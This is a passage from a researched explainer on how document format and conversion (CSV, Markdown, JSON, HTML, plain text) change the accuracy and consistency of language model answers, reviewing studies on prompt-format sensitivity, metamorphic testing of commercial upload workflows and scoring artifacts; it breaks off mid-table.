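# How Input Formatting Changes the Reliability of Language Model Answers on Structured Documents

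## What a language model receives when it reads a document

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a sequence. Employees at companies, hospitals and public bodies now upload documents such as policies, patient records and tables of accounts, and ask a model questions about them. The model receives each document as a sequence that other software has made from the file, and there is usually more than one way to make it.

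A document's *format* is the way its content is presented to the model. The same content can be given as plain text; Markdown, which marks headings and tables with symbols such as # and |; CSV, which separates the values in a row with commas; JSON, which attaches a name to each value; HTML, which uses tags to structure web pages; LaTeX, a typesetting language common in scientific papers; or an image of the page. A model's answer sometimes changes when only the format changes. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, how much of it is due to chance, and whether the formats compared held the same content.

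### From file to answer

A *document workflow* is the path from uploaded file to answer, including the converter, any tools and the model. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages: input, organisation, reasoning and output. At the input stage, the workflow identifies the file type, extracts the content and, if the document is long, cuts it into pieces. A cut in the middle of a table leaves the second piece without the header row.

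A *converter* is software that extracts text for the model from a file such as a Word document or PDF. A Word file stores its text in short runs, each with properties such as bold, font colour or highlighting. A typical converter collects the words from the body of the file, rebuilds the headings and tables, and writes out Markdown or plain text. *Conversion loss* is information in the original file that is missing from the text the model receives. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) report in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* that their converter at first missed headers, footers, footnotes and tracked changes, and that they noticed only when an outside benchmark exposed the gap.

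The large AI providers treat file types in different ways. According to OpenAI's *File inputs* documentation, its API sends the model both the extracted text and page images of a PDF. It sends only the text of a Word document, without embedded pictures or charts. For a spreadsheet or CSV file, it sends at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, along with a machine-written summary and details of the headers. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the model opens every spreadsheet with code, even one that is mostly prose.

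Anthropic's *PDF support* page describes the same pairing of page images and extracted text for PDFs. Anthropic's *Files API* guide tells developers to convert Word and Excel files to plain text themselves, while they can send a CSV file as text or pass it to a code tool. Google's Gemini models process PDFs visually, but Google warns that they receive any other document as ordinary text, without charts or formatting. One table saved as a PDF, a Word file and a CSV file can therefore reach the same model as three different inputs.

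A table must also be *serialized*, meaning converted from a two-dimensional layout into a one-dimensional string of text, because language models process text in sequence. *Toward Real-World Table Agents*, a survey by Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), names Markdown as the most common format and lists JSON, HTML, LaTeX and ordinary sentences among the alternatives.

The workflow then splits the string into *tokens*, the units in which a model processes text, and replaces each token with a number. Most systems use tokens smaller than a word. *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (Karim, Ragab Hassen and Batatia, 2025) describes byte-pair encoding, the method behind the GPT models. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set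 size. This keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into parts. Commas, pipes, braces and tags also become tokens, so a format with more punctuation takes more processing and leaves less room for other text.

The model receives this list of numbers along with the user's question, any instructions, and image data if the workflow supplies page images. It then generates an answer, which the workflow passes to a person or another program.

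A test adds a scoring step, in which a rule compares the model's answer with a reference answer. The choice of rule can change the result considerably. In *LTEM*, a proposal for an extended Markdown for tables, Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) scored five models' answers in more than one way. With HTML input, the average score was 0.812 when the wording had to match the reference after light clean-up, and 0.945 when the rule extracted the numbers and allowed a small tolerance.

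### One table in five formats

As an invented example, a dosage table covers a drug that comes as tablets and as syrup. On the page, the table has a two-level header. "Tablet (mg)" spans two columns, "Start" and "Max", and "Syrup (ml)" spans another two with the same labels. Below the header are a row for adults and a row for children.

Suppose someone asks for the maximum tablet dose for an adult. To answer correctly with 200 mg, the model must link the number to the adult row, to the maximum, and to tablets measured in milligrams. If it confused tablets with syrup, it would answer 40, the limit for the syrup.

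A simple converter might produce this plain text:

```
Tablet (mg) Syrup (ml)
Patient Start Max Start Max
Adult 50 200 10 40
Child 25 100 5 20
```

The line breaks separate the rows, but the reader has to infer the rest of the table's structure. Matching 200 to "Max" means counting positions along the line, and nothing marks where the tablet columns end and the syrup columns begin, though a careful reader can work it out from the repeated labels. Plain text can also be written as sentences ("Adults start on 50 mg of the tablet and may take up to 200 mg"), which state every relation explicitly but make the text longer.

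In CSV the same table looks like this:

```
,Tablet (mg),,Syrup (ml),
Patient,Start,Max,Start,Max
Adult,50,200,10,40
Child,25,100,5,20
```

The commas show which column each value belongs to, so 200 and the first "Max" are both in column three. But the top cell of column three is empty, and the reader has to guess whether the blank means "same heading as the cell to the left" or "no heading". The file also doesn't mark which cells are labels and which are data.

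Markdown adds a line of dashes to set off the header:

```
| | Tablet (mg) | | Syrup (ml) | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Start | Max | Start | Max |
| Adult | 50 | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| Child | 25 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
```

Standard Markdown tables allow one header row and no merged cells. The upper headings are now marked as a header, but the blanks remain, and the second row of labels, which includes "Patient", appears as a row of data.

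HTML has room for both missing pieces:

```
<table>
<tr><th rowspan="2">Patient</th><th colspan="2">Tablet (mg)</th><th colspan="2">Syrup (ml)</th></tr>
<tr><th>Start</th><th>Max</th><th>Start</th><th>Max</th></tr>
<tr><td>Adult</td><td>50</td><td>200</td><td>10</td><td>40</td></tr>
<tr><td>Child</td><td>25</td><td>100</td><td>5</td><td>20</td></tr>
</table>
```

The attribute `colspan="2"` means that "Tablet (mg)" covers two columns, and the `th` tags mark the labels as headers. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), a study of questions over documents with many tables, uses HTML for this reason. But Kim and colleagues point out that one can work out a cell's position from the tags only after interpreting the spans.

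JSON does away with the grid and nests the values:

```
[{"Patient":"Adult","Tablet (mg)":{"Start":50,"Max":200},"Syrup (ml)":{"Start":10,"Max":40}},
{"Patient":"Child","Tablet (mg)":{"Start":25,"Max":100},"Syrup (ml)":{"Start":5,"Max":20}}]
```

Here 200 is directly beside "Max", which is inside "Tablet (mg)", which is inside the adult record. All three relations are explicit, and the labels repeat for every patient. This repetition may also help the model interpret long tables. *TABQAWORLD* (2026), a study of questions over tables, suggests that rows in long Markdown and LaTeX tables are harder to interpret because each column name appears only once.

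Tian and colleagues argue that serialization inherently destroys a table's structure, whatever the format. If they mean that nobody could recover the structure, this is too strong for the HTML version, since a web browser redraws the full grid from the string. But serialization does separate cells that are close together on the page. The children's tablet maximum, 100, sits directly below the adults' 200 on the page, but 15 characters separate the two numbers in the CSV version and 65 in the HTML version, not counting line breaks.

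The versions above differ just as much in length. The table below gives each version's character count, again without line breaks, next to token counts from three studies. Kim and colleagues averaged their counts over 1,089 synthetic tables. *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark that draws on telecommunications standards, averaged over far larger tables. Nandakishore (2026), whose *JTON* proposes a more compact JSON, counted the tokens in a single set of 20 stock trades.

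| Format | Dosage table (characters) | Kim and colleagues (tokens) | *TeleTables* (tokens) | Nandakishore (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 84 | – | – | – |
| CSV | 87 | 149 | – | 408 |
| Markdown | 153 | 217 | 707 | 505 |
| JSON | 184 | – | 893 | 643 |
| HTML | 311 | 392 | 1,224 | – |
| Page image | – | – | 11,607 | – |

The order is the same in every column, but the ratios vary with the data and with small layout choices. Nandakishore's JSON figure is for the compact form, and indentation alone raises it to 1,023. The gap can narrow in whole documents. On two collections of financial documents, *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* found Markdown only 8 to 17 percent shorter than HTML, probably because much of the input was prose.

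### When two formats carry the same content

A comparison between formats is informative only if the versions differ in nothing else. Two versions have *content equivalence* when they carry the same facts and the same relations between them. To achieve this in their test files, Zhang and colleagues kept the facts, field values and links between them the same in every version. They also followed the normal conventions of each format, so that a CSV file has one field per cell rather than a whole record in one cell. They kept the instructions to the model identical and separate from the file. These rules apply only to the files as uploaded, and a converter that processes them later can still make the versions unequal.

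A flat table in CSV and JSON meets the condition. If the dosage table had two columns, patient and maximum dose, the CSV version would link each dose to a patient by position, the JSON version would do so by name, and either file could be rebuilt from the other. However, CSV cannot distinguish a null value from empty text, as Nandakishore notes. A blank in the dosage table could mean either that no maximum applies or that nobody entered one. The equivalence therefore holds when every cell has a value or when the file explains its blanks.

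The merged header in Markdown is a doubtful case of equivalence. Every word and number from the page is there, but readers can link "Tablet (mg)" to the 200 below it only if they fill each blank header cell from the left. That method fails if the table also contains cells that really are empty, or if a converter drops the blanks. *TeleTables* reproduces a table of six satellite scenarios in which one altitude, 35,786 km, covers the first two columns and another, 600 km, covers the remaining four. Without the blanks, a reader who divided the columns evenly would place the third scenario at 35,786 km instead of 600 km, about sixty times its true altitude. In the dosage table, writing the header in full as "Tablet (mg), Max" makes the Markdown version equivalent again.

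Converting a document to plain text can remove information needed to answer a question. This is conversion loss. Suppose a policy lists twenty requirements, with one in red because it takes priority. The plain-text version contains all twenty, word for word, but doesn't show which one takes priority. If a model then picks the wrong requirement, the error isn't evidence of how well it tolerates different formats, because the text it received did not contain the answer. Zhao and colleagues study this kind of document.

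### Measuring a change of answer

Four measures recur in the research. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct under the scoring rule. *Format spread* is the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst formats on one task. A *flip* is a change of answer when only the format changes. The *rerun baseline* is the share of answers that change when the model gets the same input again in the same format.

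The rerun baseline matters because language models can give different answers to identical input. If 8 answers in 100 change when the same input is rerun, then 10 flips in 100 between CSV and JSON are weak evidence that format matters, but 40 would be hard to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues count flips against the plain-text version and ran every file three times in each format. Even with the models' randomness control set to zero, repeated runs disagreed on some files.

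All of this concerns input format, but output format, the form in which a model is told to answer, also matters. *Lost in Formatting* (Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro, 2026) found across more than 280 experiments with fine-tuned models that changing only the output format sometimes shifted F1, a combined measure of correct and complete extraction, by over 40 percent.

### Three views of the effect

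Zhang and colleagues consider sensitivity to format a reliability fault in itself. In their view, a workflow that gives different answers to equivalent files is defective regardless of which answer is correct, and its operators should test for this defect as they would for any other. They describe document format as a critical factor in the reliability of such software.

Others expect stronger models and better scoring to remove most of the effect. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions over a large collection of office documents, is typical of the evidence for this view. It found that HTML tables did slightly better than Markdown tables overall, but the best format varied by model and the differences were generally modest.

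Zhao and colleagues represent a third view, that the real harm happens during conversion. If conversion removes colour, layout or a merged heading before the model receives the document, even a model that treats all formats alike will give wrong answers.

Evidence can help answer each of the questions that divide these views. Did the versions of a document in an experiment have the same content, both when they were uploaded and when they reached the model? Do answers change clearly more often between formats than between reruns of the same input? Is the difference in scores between formats smaller in newer models, or under a scoring rule that ignores differences in wording? When an answer changes, did the converter, a tool or the model itself cause it?

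## The view that format changes are a reliability fault in themselves

Those who consider format sensitivity a fault argue that the people who usually choose the format, users or whoever set up the program that exported the file, have no reason to expect the choice to affect a decision. If one clinic uploads a patient's record as a text file and another uploads the identical record as CSV, both should receive the same decision. If they don't, and the question has only one right answer, at least one clinic has a wrong answer and cannot tell this from the output.

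Evidence for this view came first from research on prompts, the text a user or developer writes for a model, and later from research on uploaded documents.

### Small changes to a prompt

In 2023, researchers usually tested a model by writing one prompt template per task, filling it with test items and reporting the accuracy. They rarely said much about the template because they assumed its layout made little difference. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, October 2023) tested that assumption by changing only the layout.

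The study used a small grammar that breaks a template into parts. In `Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>`, the words "Passage" and "Answer" are descriptors, the colon and space after each descriptor are a separator, and the two bars join the fields. For multiple-choice tasks, the grammar also covers how the options are numbered (A, 1 or I) and the marks around each number, such as (A) or [A]. Two templates count as equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors. The researchers could therefore vary separators, spacing, numbering and capital letters, but not replace a word with a synonym. The worked examples in each prompt, and their order, stayed the same.

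They ran 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks on several open models, including three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For most of the analysis, they randomly chose ten equivalent templates per task and calculated the format spread, a measure the paper introduced.

The spread in accuracy between formats reached 76 percentage points on LLaMA-2-13B. The median across models and numbers of worked examples was 7.5 points, but one task in five had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect.

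Some of the largest differences came from a single change. One task was to sort short passages into four kinds of stereotype. Accuracy was 4.3 percent when a colon followed "passage" and "answer" in the template, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and 82.6 percent when a space replaced each colon. These figures count an answer as correct if the model gives the right label a higher probability than any other valid label. Under another scoring rule, an answer is correct if the model's written output begins with the right label. The order reversed under that rule, with 61.2 percent for the colons and 33.2 percent for the spaces.

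Testing ten templates gives only a lower bound on the spread, and testing hundreds on every item takes a lot of computation. Sclar and colleagues therefore wrote a search program based on Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options with unknown rewards. The program starts with a rough estimate of each template's accuracy, then repeatedly picks a promising template, tests it on a small batch of items and updates the estimate. It uses half its evaluations to look for the best template and half to look for the worst. Across 320 templates per task, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. For LLaMA-2-70B, the median was 17.1 and the maximum 87.6. The scoring rules differed between the two models, so these figures don't show that GPT-3.5 was less sensitive.

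A template that suited one model often did not suit another. When one template beat a second on one model, it also won on another model only 56 to 61 percent of the time in the pairs compared, where chance would give 50 percent. Comparing two models on one template can therefore favour either by accident. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points, switching templates had a 14 percent chance of giving the other model a lead of at least two points.

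The paper recommends that researchers report a range of scores over plausible formats, but it accepts that a developer building a larger system can reasonably pick one format that works well enough and keep to it. This is harder with documents, because the developer controls the prompt template but not the files that users upload.

Newer models show similar results. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 characters such as commas, hashes and line breaks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst characters was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. For GPT-4o it was 45.6 points, from 78.6 percent with "@" to 33.0 percent with "?". The GPT-4o gap depends heavily on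 one bad character, since the average over all 30 was 69.3 percent with a standard deviation of 8.8. But a user who chose that character would still have received fewer than half as many correct answers as with "@".

### The same passage in another format

These experiments changed the template around the content. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead examines changes to the documents themselves. It studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for passages relevant to a question and gives the model both the question and the passages. The passages come from many sources, so their format can differ from one question to the next.

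The researchers altered five surface features of the passages: writing style, whether a person or a model had written the text, sentence order, format, and metadata such as a date or web address. For format, they put each passage's title and text into JSON, HTML, Markdown or YAML, where each field is written as a name, a colon and a value. They took 1,000 questions from a public set, half of which Mistral-7B could answer without help, and retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each, which gave them 100,000 question-passage pairs to alter.

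The researchers used two checks to guard against changes of meaning. They had a language model judge whether the original and altered passages each implied the other, and discarded any pair that failed in either direction. They also discarded any passage that had lost the exact wording of the right answer or unexpectedly gained it.

They compared the model's answer before and after each change. The *lose rate* is the share of cases that went from right to wrong, the *win rate* is the share that went from wrong to right, and the *robustness rate* is the share in which correctness stayed the same. A change from one wrong answer to another counts as robust, so these measures don't capture every change in the answer. The table shows results for cases where the passage contained the answer and the model could also answer the question without the passage.

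| Format | Mistral-7B, right to wrong (%) | Mistral-7B, wrong to right (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, right to wrong (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong to right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 9.30 | 3.67 | 11.85 | 3.69 |
| JSON | 7.96 | 3.51 | 7.01 | 4.74 |
| YAML | 4.75 | 4.35 | 5.26 | 4.80 |
| Markdown | 3.98 | 3.53 | 2.32 | 5.45 |

HTML lowered Llama's accuracy from 63.9 to 55.8 percent, while Markdown raised it to 67.0. These effects are far smaller than the extremes in the prompt studies. But the passages were only about 100 words long and the HTML added little more than a standard page header, so a careful human reader would hardly have noticed the difference. The study does not report how often answers changed when the same input was rerun, so it is unclear how many of the changes were random.

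Yang and colleagues also tested larger models on a smaller benchmark, made from cases in which both small models had been inconsistent. Correctness stayed the same across formats in 94.0 percent of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and 92.5 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, but only 87.0 percent for DeepSeek-R1, which was built on DeepSeek-V3 and trained to reason at length before answering. This is evidence that more reasoning doesn't automatically remove the problem. Because the cases were chosen for being difficult, the figures don't show how often these models change their answers on ordinary documents. On web pages retrieved through Bing, which weren't selected for difficulty, Mistral-7B stayed consistent across formats in 94.0 percent of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 90.8 percent.

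### Three relations that should hold

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct support for the view. They tested commercial workflows from uploaded file to answer, using a method from software testing called metamorphic testing. Testers often don't know the correct output for an input, but they may know how outputs should relate when inputs change in a known way. A rule describing this is called a *metamorphic relation*. For example, someone checking a program that calculates sines may not know the sine of 1.2, but does know that it must equal the sine of π − 1.2. If the program returns two different values, it has a fault.

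For document workflows, the known change is the format. Let x be the content of a document, and let f and g be two formats that carry it equally well. Slightly simplified from the paper's notation, the three relations are:

```
Same decision:   D(x, f) = D(x, g)
Same evidence:   Sim(E(x, f), E(x, g)) ≥ θ
Same stability:  S(x, f) = S(x, g)
```

D is the workflow's final decision. A workflow breaks the first relation if it approves a loan application submitted as a text file but rejects the same application submitted as JSON.

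E is the set of facts that the workflow cites for its decision, and Sim measures the overlap between two such sets. The researchers asked each workflow for up to ten facts from the file and used keywords to sort them into categories such as age, gender or symptom. Sim is the number of categories that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. If one answer cites age, gender and symptom and the other cites symptom and occupation, they share one category out of four, so Sim is 0.25. The threshold θ was 0.3, so this pair would break the relation. The rule is fairly lenient, because two answers can differ on more than half of the categories and still pass.

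S equals 1 if every run on the same file in the same format gives the same decision, and 0 otherwise. A workflow breaks the third relation if, for example, its decision on a record is always the same in Markdown but varies in CSV. If the decision varies in every format, the relation holds, because the format makes no difference to S.

None of the relations requires knowing the correct answer, so a bank could apply them to loan applications whose outcome nobody knows yet. For the same reason, they detect only one kind of fault. A workflow that rejected every application would satisfy the first and third relations, so an organisation needs other tests to find out whether the decisions are right.

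### Four workflows, four datasets, four formats

The four workflows used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen-Long. Each received files through its provider's own upload route. The formats were plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV. The researchers left out Excel files because the Google workflow returned errors when it tried to read them.

Two of the four datasets have reference answers. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from United States medical licensing exams. Construct, which the researchers assembled, contains records with demographic and healthcare fields. DiscrimEval, from Anthropic, tests whether decisions about people depend on attributes such as race or gender. Credit Card contains client records from a Taiwanese bank, and the task is to predict whether a client will default.

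The study used 250 randomly chosen instances from each dataset. Every workflow processed every instance three times in each format, which makes 4 × 4 × 250 × 4 × 3 = 48,000 runs. The table gives the share of cases that broke each relation, averaged over the four workflows.

| Dataset | Decision differs (%) | Evidence differs (%) | Stability differs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.42 | 16.43 | 51.94 |
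| Construct | 38.17 | 20.03 | 54.80 |
| DiscrimEval | 14.97 | 35.52 | 17.10 |
| Credit Card | 61.77 | 28.60 | 57.50 |
| Average | 41.33 | 25.14 | 45.33 |

The average of 41.33 percent counts a case as inconsistent if any two of the four formats led to different decisions. The chance that one particular switch changes the answer is usually lower and depends heavily on the format. In the paper's results for MedQA and Construct, averaged over the four workflows and both datasets, 6.6 percent of decisions changed from the plain-text version with Markdown, 11.5 percent with JSON and 37.1 percent with CSV. Some of these changes would also have occurred between reruns of a single format.

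### Accuracy and the trouble with CSV

Many of the changed decisions replaced a right answer with a wrong one, though a change could also be an improvement or a move from one wrong answer to another. On Construct, average accuracy over the four workflows was 93.05 percent with plain text and 67.92 percent with CSV. The next table shows the change in accuracy from plain text, in percentage points.

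| Workflow | MedQA, Markdown | MedQA, JSON | MedQA, CSV | Construct, Markdown | Construct, JSON | Construct, CSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +0.80 | +0.27 | −52.34 | 0.00 | −7.88 | −28.76 |
| Anthropic | −0.41 | +1.47 | −25.20 | −3.07 | +6.94 | −11.63 |
| Google | −0.81 | −0.13 | −1.21 | +4.97 | −4.95 | −3.75 |
| Alibaba | −0.53 | −16.56 | +1.60 | −3.33 | −1.20 | −56.00 |

The largest drop is 56.00 points, for the Alibaba workflow with CSV files from Construct. In that setting 56.00 percent of decisions also changed, so every change turned a right answer into a wrong one. The paper's abstract gives the largest drop as 53.63 percent. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from the 56.00 in the body, but the conclusion is the same with either number.

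CSV was the worst format in six of the eight combinations of workflow and dataset. JSON was the worst in the other two: Alibaba on MedQA, where CSV did slightly better than plain text, and Google on Construct. The same format can therefore severely reduce accuracy in one workflow but do no harm in another. Markdown always changed accuracy by less than five points. These results are much stronger evidence for a serious warning about CSV in particular workflows than for a general claim that any change of format is dangerous.

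This variation strengthens the case for testing. A rule such as "never upload CSV" would have protected users of the OpenAI workflow but would not have helped Alibaba users whose exam questions arrived as JSON. Nobody could have predicted the pattern from the files alone, and a provider can change it at any time by updating the model or the software that reads uploads.

### Changes in evidence and stability

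One example shows why the study also looked at the evidence cited in answers. GPT-4o received two patients' records and had to decide who needed care more urgently. Given a text file, it cited a leg fracture, noted that nothing in the records made either patient's case more urgent, and gave them equal priority. Given a CSV file, it cited the words "odd jobs" and "employee" and gave priority to Patient A. The switch changed both the decision and the grounds for it, and the new grounds were irrelevant to medical need. The study also found that some formats, especially CSV, widened differences between demographic groups.

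Across all settings, the cited evidence differed between formats in 25.14 percent of cases. In 63.56 percent of those, the decision differed too. In the other 36.44 percent, which Zhang and colleagues call silent violations, the decision stayed the same. Silent violations made up 11.11 percent of evidence changes on MedQA and 55.33 percent on DiscrimEval. An auditor who looked only at decisions would miss them, and one who read the reasons for a single format would be misled about why the workflow decides as it does.

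But the facts a model cites are not a record of how it reached its answer, and the researchers don't claim they are. The categories are also coarse. Two answers that mention the patient's age count as citing the same kind of fact, even if one says "65-year-old" and the other says "elderly", or if one gets the age wrong. Decisions can change while the kinds of fact cited stay the same. On Construct, the Alibaba workflow's decisions were inconsistent in 57.20 percent of cases, but its evidence differed in only 1.20 percent.

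Stability differed between formats in 45.33 percent of cases. The clearest example is the OpenAI workflow on Construct, where all three runs agreed on more than 95 percent of records with plain text, Markdown and JSON, but on only 14 percent with CSV. The lowest agreement in the study was 11 percent, for the Anthropic workflow, also with CSV. The Google workflow was much steadier, with differences in 17.03 percent of cases on average, compared with 67.94 percent for OpenAI.

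These figures bear on the argument that format effects are only randomness, because in the OpenAI workflow the amount of random variation depended on the format. A record uploaded once as CSV would have received a decision that another attempt might well have reversed, while the same record in Markdown would almost always have received the same decision each time. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with five runs instead of three, the same workflows had the most and the fewest violations.

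### Limits of the evidence

Few people would store a MedQA question in a CSV file, because each one is a short account of a patient followed by several possible answers. The large CSV losses on MedQA are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. But this objection doesn't apply to Construct or Credit Card, whose records consist of separate fields that fit naturally into a table. Leaving out MedQA lowers the average share of inconsistent decisions only from 41.33 to 38.30 percent.

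The equivalence of the files is less certain. A program generated all four versions from a common representation, following the rules described earlier. Two experts then checked 20 randomly chosen groups of files by hand and found no difference in meaning. With a sample of this size, up to about 14 percent of all groups could be faulty, at the 95 percent confidence level. That rate would not explain a 56-point drop, but it could explain some of the smaller differences. The experts checked only the uploaded files, not the text that reached each model.

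The study did not test file handling separately from the model. The OpenAI workflow extracted documents with a code tool, while the Anthropic and Google workflows parsed them and inserted the content into the model's input. A failure on CSV could come from the tool, the way the software rewrote the table, or the way the model read it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to document processing, partly because converting files to a better format first helped far more than taking a vote over repeated runs. But conversion changes both what the software has to process and what the model reads, so its success doesn't show which of them caused the errors. They leave testing the individual stages to future work. The distinction may not matter to a user, since the workflow is unreliable either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to repair it.

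Most of the tasks also had short, definite answers. In a trial with 15 news articles, format affected summaries too, with inconsistent results in 48.33 percent of cases, but that sample is too small to support a general estimate.

The paper's most serious limit is the models it tested. Its version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached its shutdown date on 1 June 2026, according to the AI Tools History Archive, a third-party record that cites Google's notices. The paper appeared the following month, and by September Google's release notes listed models from the Gemini 3.8 generation.

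Tests of newer models give some reason to expect smaller effects. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) changed the layout of 100 school mathematics problems in increasingly disruptive ways while keeping every word and number. The stronger of the four models tested handled these changes well, although all four failed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. In the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), 13 changes to the presentation of competition mathematics problems lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 by 3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 8 percent on average. The scores of open-weight models fell far more. Some of those changes, such as ciphers and reversed text, are much harsher than a switch from Markdown to JSON.

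*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared instructions in Markdown with the same instructions in plain text on five models. Neither format was reliably better. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 never differed by more than 1.2 points between formats, while a Qwen model scored 4.8 points higher with plain text when the prompt contained 160 instructions.

All three studies changed prompt text, and none involved an uploaded file. Their results are evidence against a current model losing 50 points because of commas alone, but they don't rule out a similar loss if software mishandles a CSV file before the model receives it.

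## The view that better scoring and stronger models largely remove the effect

Researchers who take this view accept that scores change with the format of a prompt or document, but they doubt that this matters much. They argue that some reported failures are scoring errors, because rigid rules mark correct answers as wrong when their wording changes. They also argue that most of the real failures come from weaker models and should become rarer as models improve.

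### How a scoring rule can create sensitivity

Suppose the reference answer to a multiple-choice question is "B". One prompt labels the options with letters, and the model writes "B". Another labels them with numbers, and the model writes "the second option, photosynthesis". Both answers are right, but a program that searches the output for the letter B accepts only the first, so changing the prompt appears to reduce accuracy.

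Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. They tested four small open models, including Google's Gemma-2-9B, and the commercial models GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used three multiple-choice science benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the graduate-level GPQA Diamond, and three that require free-form answers, NarrativeQA on stories, MATH on mathematics and SimpleQA on facts. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the instructions into twelve templates that differed in wording, option labels and how they asked for an answer.

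The researchers scored the results in two ways. The first, which is conventional for multiple-choice questions, counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, regardless of what the model writes. Most of the results from Sclar and colleagues were scored this way. The second uses a *model judge*, another language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the written answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing.

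On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional rule ranged from 25 percent, which is chance with four options, to 90 percent, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 and accuracy averaged 90 percent, so Gemma-2 was writing correct answers even with templates where the conventional rule scored it no better than chance.

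The paper also reports that Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge has a range of 0.17, which is inconsistent with that standard deviation. Twelve values with a range of 0.17 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.17/√24, or about 0.035, which is seven times the reported figure. The reported standard deviation is more likely to be correct than the range, because a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, produced almost the same one.

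Better scoring also made the rankings of models more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues compared the rankings under each pair of templates, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 under the conventional rule to 0.92 under the judge. On GPQA Diamond it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so changing the template could still reorder these models on hard questions.

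Rule-based scoring can also reduce the effect. For MATH, the conventional rule simplified each expression and checked whether it was algebraically equal to the reference, and its results were as stable as the model judge's. Kim and colleagues found higher scores under a rule with a numerical tolerance, which also suggests that a well-designed rule can recover many correct answers.

### What better scoring leaves unexplained

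These results weaken some of the evidence from prompt research. The largest spreads that Sclar and colleagues reported came from scoring answers by comparing probabilities, and their other scoring rule was also rigid.

But the twelve templates varied the instructions, not the material the questions were about, so no model received the same table or record in two formats. A judge can also reconcile only answers that mean the same thing. An approval and a rejection differ under any sensible scoring rule, so scoring is a poor explanation for the inconsistent decisions that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found with uploaded files.

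The study's own human raters also found changes that scoring could not explain. They checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under each of twelve templates. Correctness was the same under all twelve for 73 percent of the questions. The share was 88 percent on SimpleQA, 86 percent on ARC-Challenge, 68 percent on MATH and 52 percent on GPQA Diamond.

Hua and colleagues read this as evidence that templates have little effect. In the same results, though, about one question in four got right answers with some templates and wrong answers with others. This was true of 14 percent of the questions on ARC-Challenge, where the rated model was Gemma-2. Its average accuracy barely changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The models always chose the most probable next token, which should keep reruns similar, but the study doesn't report how much answers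 vary when the same prompt is rerun.

Model judges are themselves sensitive to the model version and the wording of the grading criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared two versions of a judge that graded 48 test items against written criteria. The newer version gave most items the same grade, and its grades had a standard deviation of 0.31 to 0.35, compared with 0.94 for the older version. Paraphrasing the criteria raised the newer version's standard deviation to between 0.45 and 0.55. This is a weak objection to Hua and colleagues' results, because deciding whether an answer matches a reference is easier than grading quality. It is a stronger objection to using model judges for open-ended work such as summaries.

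### Capability against format

*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) provides the main evidence that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of format. In 8,401 of the study's 9,649 tests, models had to write database queries in SQL. To write them, the models needed a description of the database's tables, their columns and how they connect. McMillan supplied the same description in YAML, Markdown, JSON and TOON, a compact format designed for language models.

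The test had 100 questions about a retail database with 24 tables, from simple lookups to queries that needed several steps. A query counted as correct if its results matched the reference almost completely. In one arrangement, the prompt contained the whole database description. In the other, the model searched files with *grep*, a tool that returns the lines matching a pattern, and opened the parts it needed.

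In the file arrangement, average accuracy was 75.4 percent with YAML, 74.9 with Markdown, and 72.3 with both JSON and TOON. If format had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance almost half the time (p = 0.484). The gap between groups of models was much larger, with the three strongest averaging 86.0 percent and the five open models 64.6 percent.

The results for individual models are less uniform. The table gives accuracy in percent and the format spread in percentage points, which McMillan calculated before rounding.

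| Model | YAML | Markdown | JSON | TOON | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
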